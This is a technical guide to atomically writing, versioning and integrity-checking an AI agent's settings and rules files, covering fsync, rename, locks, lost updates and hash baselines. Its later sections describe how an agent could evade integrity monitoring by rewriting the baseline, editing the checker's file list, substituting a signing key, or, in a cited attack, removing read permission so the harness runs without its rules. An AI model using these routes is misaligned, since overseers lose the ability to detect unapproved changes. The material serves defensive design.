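| Rename, no fsync of the content | Whole old or whole new file | The old file, or the new name with empty or partial content |
| Rename, no fsync of the directory | Whole old or whole new file | Whole old or whole new file, even long after the change |
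| All five steps | Whole old or whole new file | Whole old or whole new file; the new one once step 5 has returned |

The program should call fsync on the same open file that it wrote through, as the code above does. Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) argues that the call covers only data written through that opening of the file. In practice, Linux flushes everything cached for the file, but there is no reason to depend on that. On macOS, fsync sends the data to the drive but doesn't make the drive empty its own cache, so a program that needs durability has to request it separately with F_FULLFSYNC.

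### How often programs get it wrong

Developers of the Linux file system XFS write in the patch series *xfs: atomic file content exchanges* that people get this sequence wrong "all the time". Pillai and colleagues had measured the problem in 2014 using two tools.

The first, BOB, tested six Linux file systems in 16 configurations. It recorded the blocks that a small program sent to the disk, then wrote some of them in other permitted orders to produce the disk images a crash could leave. It ran the file system's recovery on each image and checked the result. Such a test can show that a file system lacks a property but can't prove that it has one. BOB found no case in which overwriting a single disk sector went wrong, and no file system that wrote several blocks atomically. Renames appeared atomic on every tested file system that uses journaling or copy-on-write, as the usual ones do today.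 File systems, and even settings of the same file system, differed in whether new content reached the disk before later operations.

The second tool, ALICE, examined 11 widely used programs, including Git, SQLite and PostgreSQL. It recorded each program's system calls during a typical task, worked out which file states a crash could leave, and ran a checker on each state. It found 60 places where a program depended on behaviour that file systems don't guarantee. Of these, 25 could leave the program unable to open its data, 17 made some reads or writes fail, 12 lost data the user had reason to think was saved, and 5 caused silent errors. Git, for example, needed appended text to reach the disk before a later rename. If the order changed, every further commit failed.

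Seven programs lost saved data, six because they failed to flush a directory and two because they failed to flush a file. Developers acted on five of the reported faults, three of which concerned the directory flush. HDFS and ZooKeeper developers complained that Java, the language both systems are written in, made it hard to flush a directory.

The figure of 60 is pessimistic because ALICE assumed a file system weaker than most real ones and even allowed for a rename that stops halfway. On ext4 in its ordinary mode, 17 of the faults could occur, and on Btrfs, which reorders more aggressively, 31 could. The programs have had twelve years of updates since, so the study is no guide to their current bugs. It does show that well-tested software can be missing a step and still appear to work for years on common set-ups. A home-made file writer in an agent harness is likely to fail in the same way.

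### Links, permissions and leftover files

Renaming works only within one file system. If a program puts its temporary file in /tmp, which is often a separate file system, the rename fails with the error EXDEV. Some helpers, such as Python's `shutil.move`, hide the error by copying the bytes over the destination instead, so a reader can see a half-written file and a crash can leave one behind. If the user has mounted only config.json into the agent's container, a rename onto it fails inside the container because the file is a mount point. If a program on the host replaces the file, the container keeps showing the old one. Mounting the whole folder avoids both container problems.

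If config.json is a symbolic link, for example to a file in a repository of personal settings, the rename replaces the link itself. The agent then reads 60 from a new ordinary file while the repository's copy still contains 30. The writer can instead resolve the link first and carry out the procedure in the real file's folder, but it then needs to check that the agent may change that file, because the link could lead anywhere. A rename also separates hard links, which are multiple names for the same file, because the other names keep the old content. Some backup tools save their copies as hard links and depend on this, since overwriting the original in place would change the backup too.

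The replacement is a new file, so it belongs to the account that created it and has that account's default permissions. `mkstemp` makes files that only their owner can read, so a harness running under another account couldn't read its settings. To prevent this, the code above copies the permission bits from the old file before the rename. It doesn't copy access-control lists or the owner, and changing the owner normally requires administrator rights.

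Rename requires the right to change the folder but, in an ordinary folder, no rights over the file it replaces. An agent that can write to the folder can therefore replace a read-only rules.md that belongs to someone else. Permissions protect self-state from this only if the folder also belongs to another principal.

Copying the old file's modification time to the new file is a mistake. Early versions of atomwrite (2026), a command-line tool that lets agents do the five-step write, did this. Build programs such as make and cargo compare modification times, so they treated changed files as unchanged and did not rebuild. A harness that reloads its settings when the modification time changes would also miss the edit.

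If the process dies between creating the temporary file and renaming it, the temporary file stays behind and may contain passwords. The program writing the file should delete old temporary files when it starts, recognising them by name and age so that it doesn't remove one that another process is still using. The name also matters because a harness that loads every .md file from a memory folder would load a half-written leftover ending in .md too. Extra safety files, such as journals and backups, also pile up. atomwrite can keep journals, which are small files that record a write's progress. It added a command to clean them up in June 2026 and an automatic clean-up at start two days later. It also added a command to clean up old backups.

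### Open files and Windows

On Linux and macOS, a process that opened config.json before the rename keeps reading the complete old version until it closes the file. This protects a process that is partway through reading a long file, but a harness that opens the file only once, at the start, will not read the new limit. If a process still has the old file open for writing, its writes go into a file that no longer has a name, and the system discards that file when the process closes it. Programs that watch a single file for changes can also lose track of it after the rename, so they should watch the folder instead.

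Windows often refuses the rename while another program, such as an editor, a backup program or a virus scanner, has the target open. The refusal leaves the old file intact, so the writer can wait a moment and retry a few times before reporting failure. The older OpenClaw code instead copies the new content over the target. That copy isn't atomic, and another program is likely to be reading the file at the time.

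Flushing is also weaker on Windows. atomwrite lists its directory flush there as "best effort", and if Windows denies it permission to flush a file, it logs a warning and continues.

### When fsync reports an error

Retrying fsync after it returns an error, as it can on a failing drive, can lose data. The database PostgreSQL retried for 20 years. After a failed call, Linux marked the unsaved data as clean, meaning already on disk, so the second call found nothing to write and reported success. PostgreSQL then discarded the log it could have used to recover the data.

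Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, tested what Linux file systems do when fsync fails. They ran ext4, XFS and Btrfs on kernel 5.2.11 and used a module between the file system and the disk to make only one chosen write fail in each run. One workload changed the middle block of a three-block file, another appended blocks, and both called fsync again after the failure. They repeated each workload until every write in it had failed once.

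All three file systems marked the data clean after the failed fsync, and none tried to write it again. On ext4 and XFS, the new content stayed in memory and programs kept reading it until the system restarted or needed the memory. After that, they read the old content of the disk blocks. Btrfs went back to the old content at once.

If a program ignores the error and renames the temporary file anyway, then on ext4 the harness may read a limit of 60 from config.json for days. After a restart, it may instead find whatever those disk blocks held before, which for a new file can be anything. Rereading the file right after writing it and comparing digests would not reveal the problem, because the data would come from memory.

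The procedure above handles this error safely because the old file is still in place when `os.fsync` raises an exception. The function deletes the temporary file, and config.json still contains 30. The caller should then start over with a new temporary file and write every byte again. If that fails too, the drive is probably faulty, and the agent should stop changing its files and tell someone.

An error in step 5 needs different handling because the new file is already in use, and the only doubt is whether it would survive a crash. Directory changes go through the file system's journal, and when a journal write failed in the tests, ext4 switched to read-only and XFS shut down. The caller should record the change as made but not confirmed durable, and expect further writes to fail.

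Even the full procedure can miss a failed write under ext4's uncommon data=journal option, which writes file content to the journal first. With this option, the first fsync succeeded and the error appeared only at the next fsync of the same file. A program that flushes each temporary file once would therefore miss the error, although the system log did record the failed write.

Rebello and colleagues then built CuttleFS, an emulated file system that reproduces these reactions, and ran five data stores on it while each saved a single record. Redis did not check the result of fsync. The other four had strategies for handling a failed fsync, but none was sufficient in every case. By then PostgreSQL had been changed to crash deliberately when fsync fails and then rebuild its state from its log. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes.

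A post on the OpenLDAP mailing list argues that CuttleFS simulates failures that can't happen to LMDB, one of the five data stores, because LMDB writes the page in question in one synchronous operation. This objection applies to the emulator and the conclusions about applications. The finding that matters for config.json, that Linux marked unsaved data as clean, came from the real file systems.

The kernel in these tests dates from 2019, but a program writing files still has no good reason to expect better behaviour. Despair Labs pointed out in 2025 that the definition of fsync doesn't specify the state of the data after an error.

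### What Linux offers in 2026

Linux has gained ways to update a file atomically without renaming it. One is the untorn write, in which a group of blocks reaches the disk whole or not at all. Corbet (2026) reports in *The ongoing quest for atomic buffered writes* that ext4 and XFS support it for direct I/O, where a program bypasses the page cache. For ext4, the storage device must support it too, according to the Linux kernel's *Atomic Block Writes*.

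Ordinary file tools use buffered writes, which go through the page cache and still aren't guaranteed to be atomic. Proposals to add this guarantee had stalled because they would complicate the kernel and some developers doubted the need. PostgreSQL is the main candidate for using it. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, expects that well over half of its users could not benefit from direct I/O. By March 2026 the discussion was moving towards write-through, in which the kernel starts sending the data to the disk at once, so that it doesn't have to keep track of atomic writes waiting in memory. The patches for this, *Add buffered write-through support to iomap & xfs*, were at their second draft in April. In August, Ojaswin Mujoo was answering comments on the third, which was still a request for comments. Corbet predicted, not entirely seriously, that a solution would take another half-dozen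 or so developer conferences.

Untorn writes would help little with an agent's settings files. They suit a database that rewrites fixed-size pages in place, whereas rules.md grows by a line at a time and config.json is a few hundred bytes long.

The other addition, which comes closer to what an agent needs, lets XFS exchange the contents of two files. According to the manual page *ioctl_xfs_exchange_range(2)*, readers see either all of the old contents or all of the new, even if the system fails. A program creates a temporary file, which doesn't need a name, writes the new version into it and makes a system call to exchange the two. With an extra flag, the call returns only when the data and the exchange are on disk.

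Because only the contents move, config.json remains the same file. It keeps its owner, permissions and hard links, a symbolic link to it still works, and a process that has it open sees the new content. A nameless temporary file also disappears by itself after a crash. However, if the exchange happens between two reads, a process reading a long file in pieces could get the start of the old version and the end of the new one. Replacing the file with rename prevents this.

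The exchange is unconditional, so programs have to coordinate their writes themselves. The variant in *ioctl_xfs_commit_range(2)* makes the exchange only if the target hasn't changed since the writer last sampled it, which helps when several agents share a file. Both calls are specific to XFS, and the two files must be on the same mounted file system. A harness that has to run on laptops with ext4, macOS or Windows still needs the rename, and could use the exchange only where it is available.

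### OpenClaw's configuration writer

The older code of OpenClaw, an agent harness, follows much of this procedure when it saves settings to openclaw.json. The code checks the new settings against a schema, a formal description of the allowed fields and values, and stops if they don't fit. It then adds the program version and the current time, and writes the result to a temporary file in the same folder. Only the file's owner can read it, and its name contains the process number and a random identifier.

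Next the writer deletes openclaw.json.bak.4, shifts the other numbered backups up by one, renames .bak to .bak.1 and copies the current settings to .bak, which makes five old versions. It ignores any error in these steps, so a change can go ahead without a backup. Then it renames the temporary file to openclaw.json, replacing the current file.

The rename keeps other processes from seeing half a configuration, apart from the Windows case described earlier. But the code flushes neither the file nor the folder, so a power cut shortly after a change could leave an empty or partial openclaw.json on a file system that doesn't write the data out before the rename. The code doesn't flush the backup copy either, so the newest backup could be lost too. Adding the two fsync calls would take a few lines and add little delay for a file that changes a few times a day. *Config System*, a set of outside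 notes on a later version, describes the same method of a temporary file, a rename and rotated backups, and also mentions a log of configuration changes.

OpenClaw's newer documentation (also available in Hindi as *कॉन्फ़िगरेशन*) describes more protection against bad content. OpenClaw's own writers check the complete configuration as it would stand after the change. If it fails the schema or looks like a destructive overwrite, OpenClaw leaves the active file unchanged and saves the rejected version next to it under a name beginning with openclaw.json.rejected. The check for destructive overwrites helps because atomic replacement installs whatever it receives. If a model produces only the first half of a file, the five steps will install that half. atomwrite has a similar check that, in some modes, blocks a write that would shrink a file by more than half.

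According to the documentation, openclaw.json must also be an ordinary file. Users who keep their settings elsewhere have to give OpenClaw the file's real path, which avoids the trouble with symbolic links.

A person or an agent can still edit openclaw.json directly, without the writer. The running harness, which OpenClaw calls the Gateway, validates such an edit before using it. If the edit is invalid, a running Gateway skips it and a starting one refuses to start. This is safer than the older code, which carried on with an empty configuration. The user has to repair the file by running `openclaw doctor --fix`, which can restore the last version known to be good. OpenClaw restores the whole file only through this command, so that a problem with one plugin doesn't also roll back the user's unrelated settings.

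"Known to be good" has a narrow meaning here, because a schema that requires only a positive number would also accept the mistaken timeout of 60000.

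## Several files and several writers

The running example changes two files, but a rename replaces only one. If the agent replaces rules.md and then config.json, each atomically, the new rule applies with the old limit between the two renames. This normally lasts a few milliseconds, but a session that starts during that time and loads both files only once keeps the contradiction until it ends, and a crash during that time leaves it on disk.

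Writing the files in the right order can make the gap harmless. If the agent writes config.json first, it briefly has more time than its old rules need, and nothing breaks. To undo the change, it has to restore rules.md first. Some changes have no safe order. If config.json renames a tool and rules.md tells the agent which name to call, either new file is wrong without the other.

Sometimes the dependency can also be removed. For example, the new line in rules.md could tell the agent to run the whole suite in one command only if "timeout_sec" is at least 60, which would make the line correct with either version of config.json.

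### One pointer to a complete version

The general solution is to prepare both files out of sight and make them current with a single rename. The agent's files go into numbered folders, one for each complete version, and a symbolic link named `current` points to the version in use:

```
agent-state/
  current -> versions/42
  versions/42/   config.json (30)   rules.md (old)
  versions/43/   config.json (60)   rules.md (new)
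```

A change then takes five steps:

1. The writer copies everything in version 42 to a new folder, 43.
2. It edits both files there and checks them. No session reads this folder yet.
3. It flushes the files and the new folder to disk, and also the `versions` folder, which holds the new folder's name.
4. It creates a second symbolic link, under a temporary name, that points to 43, and renames it to `current`.
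5. It flushes `agent-state`, so that the switch survives a power cut.

A crash before step 4 leaves version 42 in use, with an unfinished folder to clean up. The agent can undo the change by pointing `current` back at version 42, which is still complete.

As with an ordinary file, the writer has to rename the new link into place rather than delete the old one first. Lix, a fork of the package manager Nix, does this in code inherited from early Nix. According to a comment in that code, a process following the link will see the old target or the new one, but never an error. The function doesn't flush anything to disk, so this guarantee covers other processes but not power cuts. It also uses a fixed temporary name, so a crash between creating the link and renaming it would leave behind a link that makes the next switch fail.

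Programs that read the files also have to avoid mixing versions. A harness that opens `current/config.json` and then `current/rules.md` follows the link twice, so if the switch happens in between, it gets the old settings with the new rules. It should look up the link's target once and read both files from that folder. A harness that loads `rules.md` at the start of a session and rereads `config.json` before every command has to either use one version for the whole session or reload both files when the version changes.

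Finished versions should be read-only. Otherwise a program that saves to `current/config.json` changes version 43 itself, and the folder no longer holds what someone checked. Old versions need to stay until no session uses them. Creating symbolic links on Windows can require special rights, so the pointer there can be a text file containing the number 43, which the writer replaces by rename.

### Systems that update this way

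Nix and the Linux distribution built on it, NixOS, have used this design for years. Nix's *Profiles* describes how each version of a package gets its own folder, whose name begins with a hash of everything used to build it, including source code and compiler flags. Versions that differ in any way therefore never share a folder, and installing one can't damage another. Each installation creates a new folder of links to the chosen packages and a numbered link to that folder, called a generation. The last step switches the user's profile from, say, generation 42 to generation 43, and the command `nix-env --rollback` switches it back.

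OSTree does something similar for whole operating systems. Its *Atomic Upgrades* states that a crash or power cut during an upgrade leaves either the old system or the new one. OSTree downloads only the files it lacks, verifies each file's checksum, and assembles the new system in a separate folder, using hard links so that unchanged files take up no extra space. A symbolic link points to the current boot configuration, which is in one of two folders, numbered 0 and 1. OSTree writes the new configuration to the other folder and then switches the link to it.

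The running system does not change until the machine restarts. This also solves the reader's problem, because the machine uses a single version between restarts. An agent can do the same by choosing one version at the start of each session and using it until the session ends.

Another common arrangement, which Fedora's *RpmOstree* mentions, has two system partitions, A and B. The updater writes the new system to the partition that isn't in use, and the machine starts from it next time. This is simple and keeps the previous system intact, but it needs space for two complete systems and keeps only one earlier version.

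Like a single rename, these switches install whatever they receive, including a limit of 60000.

### Git commits and database transactions

Git can replace the numbered folders. A commit covers both files at once, because Git stores the new content first and then moves the branch to the new commit in a single step. By default Git doesn't flush every new object to disk, so a commit that has to survive a power cut needs `core.fsync` set to `all`.

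A commit alone has no effect on a harness that reads ordinary files. The committed files must be put into use in a separate step, activation. The usual command for this, `git checkout`, replaces files one at a time, which brings back the gap between updating rules.md and updating config.json. An agent can activate a commit safely by having Git write it to a new folder, for example with `git worktree add --detach`, and then switching the pointer to that folder. The harness can also read each file directly from a chosen commit with `git show`.

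If the files have to stay in one fixed folder, the harness can record the target commit before it starts the checkout. On each startup, it finishes any interrupted checkout before loading the agent's files. A crash then can't leave a lasting mix of old and new files, although a session that is already running could still read one.

A database transaction does the same job inside one program. With SQLite, a database that lives in an ordinary file, and a table that holds each file's text in a row, the change looks like this:

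```sql
BEGIN IMMEDIATE;
UPDATE self_state SET content = :new_config WHERE name = 'config.json';
UPDATE self_state SET content = :new_rules  WHERE name = 'rules.md';
COMMIT;
```

Another process that reads both rows within one transaction gets both old texts or both new ones. If the machine crashes before the commit, SQLite discards the half-finished change the next time a program opens the database. But people can't open rules.md in an editor, and the agent can't use its file tools on it. Exporting the rows to ordinary files would bring back the two-file problem. For a few short text files, the folders with a pointer are probably better. A database makes more sense for a large memory that many sessions write to.

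### How one session erases another's change

None of this stops two writers from undoing each other's work. In the timeline below, two sessions change different settings in the same config.json, and each saves the whole file with a correct atomic replacement.

| Time | Session A | Session B | On disk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads config.json | | "timeout_sec" 30, "log_level" info |
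| 10:00:10 | | Reads config.json | "timeout_sec" 30, "log_level" info |
| 10:00:20 | Saves its copy with "timeout_sec" 60 | | "timeout_sec" 60, "log_level" info |
| 10:01:00 | | Saves its copy with "log_level" debug | "timeout_sec" 30, "log_level" debug |

Database textbooks call this a lost update. The file is always valid and neither session gets an error, so session A may then tell the user that the limit is 60.

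The pointer has the same weakness. If two sessions both copy version 42 and save their changes as versions 43 and 44, version 44 lacks the change in 43. OSTree faces a similar problem because administrators edit the settings in `/etc` while a new system is being prepared elsewhere. It compares the running settings with the defaults they started from, keeps the files that someone has changed and takes the rest from the new system. It compares whole files, so a file that an administrator has edited normally stops receiving new defaults. Two sessions may change different lines of config.json, so a merge would have to work setting by setting.

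### Locks and digest checks

A lock makes writers take turns. On Linux and macOS, a program can ask the operating system for an exclusive lock with `flock`, and other programs that ask for the same lock wait until it is free. If a program crashes while holding the lock, the system releases it.

A lock that covers only the write doesn't help here, because session B would wait its turn and then save its outdated copy. The lock has to cover everything from reading the file to replacing it, but a model can easily take a minute to decide on an edit, and every other session would have to wait.

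The alternative is to let every writer read freely and check for changes before writing. The session computes a digest of config.json when it reads the file, then hashes the file on disk again before saving. If the digest has changed, it starts over from the new version instead of writing. In the timeline, B would find a different digest at 10:01:00 and have to reread the file. A digest is safer than the modification time because two quick writes can have the same modification time, and some programs set the time themselves.

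Without a lock, the check still leaves a gap, because comparing and renaming are separate operations. Session A can hash the file and find the expected digest, and B can do the same before A renames its copy into place. A's rename then sets the limit to 60, and B's rename sets it back to 30. The gap is now a few milliseconds instead of a minute, which makes the fault rarer but also harder to reproduce. An ordinary rename can't be made conditional on the target's content. The XFS call that commits an exchange only if the file is unchanged can do this, but it works only on that file system.

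Using both closes the gap. The session reads and thinks without a lock, and then takes the lock for the few milliseconds that the check and the replacement need. This function uses `replace_file` from the previous section:

```python
import fcntl, hashlib

def save_if_unchanged(path, seen, data):   # seen: digest of the version read
    with open(path + ".lock", "a") as lock:
        fcntl.flock(lock, fcntl.LOCK_EX)   # wait for our turn
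        with open(path, "rb") as f:
            now = hashlib.sha256(f.read()).hexdigest()
        if now != seen:
            raise RuntimeError("file changed since it was read")
        replace_file(path, data)           # closing the lock file frees it
```

Each session locks a separate file, config.json.lock, which is never replaced or deleted. Locking config.json itself would fail after the first rename. A session that had been waiting would get the lock on the old file, which no longer has a name, while a new session would open and lock the new file, and both could then write at the same time.

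`flock` only restrains programs that use it. A text editor or shell command can still write at any time, so file permissions have to block any writer that doesn't use the lock. Some programs instead treat the existence of a lock file as the lock. If such a program crashes, the file stays behind, so other programs usually ignore lock files older than a few seconds. But then a laptop that goes to sleep in the middle of a write can wake up and finish it after another session has taken the lock.

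When the check fails, the session should redo its edit on the file's current contents instead of saving its old text again with a fresh digest. For `config.json`, the harness can keep the request, "set `timeout_sec` to 60 if it is still 30", and apply it to the current file, which preserves B's log level. For `rules.md`, the model should read the new text before trying again, since another session may have added a rule that conflicts with its own.

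The check has to include every file the decision depended on, not only the file being written, under one lock for all of them. Suppose the limit is already 60. Session A reads both files and adds the line to rules.md that relies on this value. Meanwhile, session B reads both files, finds no rule that needs a minute, and lowers the limit to 30. If each session checks only the file it writes, it finds that file unchanged, and the two writes together produce the contradiction from the start of this section. This is known in databases as write skew.

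With numbered versions this is easy. The writer takes the lock, confirms that `current` still points to the version it copied, and then points `current` to the new one. This one comparison covers all the files, provided that nobody edits a finished version. Similarly, `git update-ref` accepts the old commit along with the new one and refuses to move the branch if it no longer points to the old commit.

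### One process that does all the writing

The remaining option is to let a single process write the files and have every session send it requests. The process handles requests one at a time, so it needs no lock against the sessions. Its main advantage over a lock is that no session can bypass it by accident, provided it runs under its own principal and the sessions can't write to the folder.

Each request still needs to include either the single setting to change or the digest of the version it started from. Otherwise, if session B sends a whole config.json based on its outdated copy, the process will save it and A's change will disappear as before. The process should also read the file from disk before each change, in case a person with the necessary rights has edited it by hand. If the process stops, sessions can't change the files until it restarts, which is inconvenient but safe for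 instructions and settings.

### Claude Code and Copilot CLI

Two of the most widely used coding agents have had these faults. One is Claude Code, which keeps `.claude.json` in the user's home folder. According to Anthropic, this file holds account details, per-project trust decisions, and settings for MCP servers, which connect the agent to outside tools. Claude Code writes the file itself, and every session on the machine shares it, so unrelated changes by different sessions end up in the same file.

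On 26 February 2026, Claude Code 2.1.59 fixed a corruption of the settings file that could wipe the user's login when several instances ran at once, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). The same day, Anthropic reported heavy write contention for `.claude.json` on Windows, starting with that version, in status updates relayed by IsDown's *Claude Code showing JSON parse error unexpected EOF and writing excessive files* (2026). Less than three hours after the first update, Anthropic announced a fix in version 2.1.61, whose changelog entry lists concurrent writes as the cause of the corruption. Anthropic added that it was watching corruption rates because the failure was intermittent and depended on the environment.

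Anthropic doesn't explain in its notes how concurrent writes caused the damage, but the parse error in IsDown's title suggests that the file was cut short. An atomic replacement doesn't leave a truncated file while the machine keeps running, so at least some of the writes were probably not atomic. On Windows, a non-atomic write can happen when the system refuses a rename because another program has the file open, and the writer then overwrites the file directly. A writer that can't get the lock or complete the rename should retry, and if it still fails, report the failure and leave the old file unchanged.

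Two days after the fix, version 2.1.63 began sharing project settings and the agent's automatic memory between Git worktrees, the separate working folders that people often use to keep parallel agents apart. Agents in different worktrees of one project can now write to the same memory.

GitHub's Copilot CLI shows the difference between torn files and lost updates. Version 1.0.56 began writing settings files atomically to prevent data loss when several processes run at once, according to the 29 May release notes reproduced in *npm @github/copilot 1.0.56* (2026).

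Atomic writes could solve only part of that. Six months later, on 27 November, a pre-release version fixed the commands that switch MCP servers on and off, so that changes to different servers survive when the commands run at the same time, according to the notes collected in Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The cause isn't given in the notes, but losing one of two simultaneous changes to separate entries is the typical symptom of a lost update.

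GitHub's Copilot CLI already splits some of its settings, with one documented file for MCP servers and another for language servers, which supply information about program code. Separate files keep unrelated changes apart, but two commands that change MCP settings can still conflict.

A pre-release from the day before the MCP fix has a related safeguard. If Copilot CLI can't read or parse config.json, it now starts without plugins and leaves the file unchanged. A program that instead loads default settings and later saves them can overwrite whatever was still recoverable in the file, so a brief read error leads to permanent loss.

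## Recomputing hashes against a baseline

After the agent saves the new config.json and rules.md, it has two hash checks to make, which people often confuse. A read-back check compares the bytes the agent meant to write with the bytes now in the file to find faulty writes. A drift check compares the files on disk with the baseline, the list of files and digests that someone last approved, to find changes that nobody approved.

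Suppose the agent replaces config.json atomically but edits rules.md with a shell command that dies just after emptying the file. In this table, short names such as c60 stand for SHA-256 digests:

| Path | Approved (version 42) | Intended (version 43) | On disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | c30 | c60 | c60 |
| rules.md | r-old | r-new | e3b0c442…7852b855 |
| The whole list | L42 | L43 | Neither |

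The one real digest is that of an empty file. Recognising it is useful because a write that stops right after emptying a file leaves a file with this digest. A program also produces it when it hashes nothing by mistake, for example because it has already read the file to the end. A file that breaks off halfway has a digest that looks like any other.

The read-back check passes for config.json and fails for rules.md. The drift check against version 42 fails for both files. It would have failed even if both writes had worked, because nobody has approved version 43 yet. After approval, version 43 becomes the baseline and only the intended content passes.

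For the read-back check, the writer has to hash the new content in memory before saving it. If it takes the expected digest from the saved file instead, it compares the file with itself, and here it would record the empty file as the correct rules.md. The best time for the check is just before the rename, when the writer can still discard a bad temporary file and keep the old version. The check catches truncated writes and unwanted conversions, such as Windows line endings added by a library. It can miss a failed disk write, as described earlier.

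### What the baseline has to list

Standard Linux tools can produce a simple baseline:

```sh
sha256sum config.json rules.md > baseline.txt   # the list
sha256sum baseline.txt                          # one digest for the whole list
sha256sum --check baseline.txt                  # the drift check
```

The digest of the list identifies the state of both files in 64 characters, which is convenient for an approval or a log entry. The paths have to be in the same order and format every time, or identical files will give different list digests.

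The third command checks only the files on the list. If someone adds a file to the agent's memory folder, the check still passes, and the harness loads the new file at the next session. A proper checker also compares each folder's contents with the list.

Content digests don't cover permissions either. One kind of attack that Chen and colleagues tested only removes read permission from a file. A harness that treats an unreadable rules.md as missing will then run without its rules, but a checker with administrator rights can still read the file and will find the digest correct. The baseline should therefore include owners and permissions. It should leave out modification times and inode numbers (the file system's internal file numbers), because atomic replacement changes both even when the content stays the same.

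Some programs change a settings file every time they save it, even if no setting has changed. The older OpenClaw code described earlier adds the current time to openclaw.json on each save, which changes the digest. Keeping such fields in a separate file is easier than making the checker ignore them.

### When to check, and the gap before use

A drift check is most useful when the harness starts or loads a file, just before any change to that file would take effect. Checks at fixed intervals help with long sessions but can miss short-lived changes. If a wrong value stays in config.json for ten minutes, an hourly check has a one-in-six chance of catching it. Small files take almost no time to hash, but 54 GB of weights take 54 seconds at one gigabyte per second.

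Even a check immediately before loading leaves a gap. The checker may hash config.json and find it correct, and another session may then replace the file before the harness opens it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The harness can avoid it by reading each file once and using the same bytes that it hashed:

```python
import hashlib, os

def load_approved(folder, baseline):       # baseline: {path: digest}
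    content = {}
    for path, digest in baseline.items():
        with open(os.path.join(folder, path), "rb") as f:
            data = f.read()
        if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != digest:
            raise RuntimeError(path + " differs from the baseline")
        content[path] = data
    return content                         # parse these bytes, not the files
```

Because both digests come from one list, the function also rejects a new rules.md combined with an old config.json.

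Program code is harder to check safely. If the harness checks a tool's script and then starts Python with the script's name, Python opens the file again, and it may have changed since the check. The harness can instead copy the checked bytes to a folder that the agent can't write to and run that copy, along with checked copies of any modules it imports. Weights have a similar problem because many programs map a weight file into memory and read parts of it from disk as they need them. If another process overwrites the file after the check, the running model changes.

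### Verification by the kernel

Linux can verify a file's data each time it is read from disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes how this works for single files on ext4, f2fs and Btrfs. After writing a file, a program asks the kernel to protect it. The kernel builds a Merkle tree by hashing each block of the file, usually 4,096 bytes, then packing the hashes into blocks and hashing those, until a single hash remains. From then on, the kernel refuses to open the file for writing and checks each block against the tree as it is read from disk. A program that tries to read altered data gets an error.

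With SHA-256, 128 hashes fit in a block, so each level of the tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below. A 54 GB weight file has about 13 million blocks, so its tree has four levels and takes up about 0.4 GB. The kernel needs at most five hash computations to verify a block. A program can also get the digest of the whole file immediately, without the 54-second wait.

Editing a file protected by fs-verity requires creating a new one, which atomic replacement does anyway. The writer closes the temporary file, turns on fs-verity for it and then renames it into place. But fs-verity doesn't stop anyone from renaming or deleting a protected file, so an agent with rights to the folder can put an ordinary file in its place. The harness therefore has to confirm that fs-verity is on and compare the file's digest with the baseline. The baseline has to contain the fs-verity digest, which differs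 from the output of `sha256sum`. Copies and restored backups aren't protected until a program turns fs-verity on for them.

For a short config.json, reading the file once is simpler and closes the same gap. fs-verity makes more sense for model weights and large programs. The kernel's developers intend it mainly for files such as executables that a package manager installs.

The Linux kernel documentation describes *dm-verity*, which verifies a whole disk volume and makes it read-only. It could protect the harness and the checker in a system image that an administrator replaces as a unit, but not files that the agent edits.

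A third mechanism, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), hashes files as programs load them. An administrator selects the files by writing a policy in the format defined in the Linux kernel documentation (2008). IMA can record the hashes in a log (measurement) or use them to check files on the machine itself (appraisal). According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, measurement needs a TPM (a security chip) and an independent verifier. Measurement only records what was loaded, so a bad rules.md would still reach the agent.

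According to a February 2025 patch on Linux kernel Patchwork, IMA records a violation when a program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, or vice versa. Sessions that overwrite config.json in place would fill the log with violations. Atomic replacement avoids most of them because the writer works on a separate file.

### Tripwire and AIDE

Administrators have compared files with stored digests for more than thirty years. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire in November 1992, after a series of Internet break-ins in which administrators struggled to find all the back doors that intruders left behind. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) reports that thousands of sites were using it by February 1994.

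Tripwire improved on older checklists, which recorded file lengths and dates, mainly by storing cryptographic digests. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) shows why a short checksum isn't enough. A workstation of the time took 0.42 seconds to make an altered 47-kilobyte login program match the original's 16-bit checksum without changing its length, and four hours to match a 32-bit checksum. In the paper's comparison of 254,686 real files, there were thousands of collisions between 16-bit checksums and none between 128-bit digests. Researchers have since broken MD5, one of Tripwire's two default functions, so a baseline today should use SHA-256 or a function of similar strength.

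Tripwire caught several intruders. To its developers' surprise, it also revealed unannounced changes by administrators and, in at least one case, a failing disk.

AIDE (Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment) is a similar tool that is still maintained, and Debian's *aide* page lists version 0.19.5. Users write patterns to choose which files it checks, and a careless pattern can exclude too much. *The AIDE manual*, by Lehti, Haber and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that ignores a system file called utmp. Without a dollar sign to mark the end of the name, the rule also ignores a folder called utmp_root_kit. A rule meant to skip an agent's memory folder could likewise skip a new file called memory_rules.md.

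### Who may update the baseline

An agent that can write to the baseline can update it to match any change, so a matching hash doesn't show that the agent left the file unchanged. The baseline can still reveal accidents, such as another program truncating a file.

The same result can happen without an attack if a program accepts the current files as the new baseline after every session. An unapproved line in rules.md then raises at most one alert and counts as approved from the next day. Lehti and colleagues say AIDE's update can run every night, but they recommend always replacing the active baseline by hand. Tripwire's interactive mode prompts the user about each changed file separately, because Kim and Spafford considered reviewing updates as important as reviewing alerts.

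A separate principal therefore owns the baseline, and the agent can only read it. The checker and its configuration need the same protection, because an agent that can edit the list of paths can remove rules.md from it. Kim and Spafford recommended keeping the Tripwire database on read-only media or a secure server. They noted that an intruder could substitute another database during an update, and suggested installing updates while nobody else could use the machine. In an agent system, the gate can write the new baseline itself after the decision, from the same bytes it examined.

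A digitally signed baseline can be stored where the agent can write. The gate signs the list of digests with a private key, and the harness verifies the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who changes a digest would need the private key to produce a new valid signature, so the agent must not be able to read that key or get a signing program to sign whatever it submits. The agent must also be unable to replace the public key in the harness, because it could then sign the list with its own key.

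### Old versions with valid signatures

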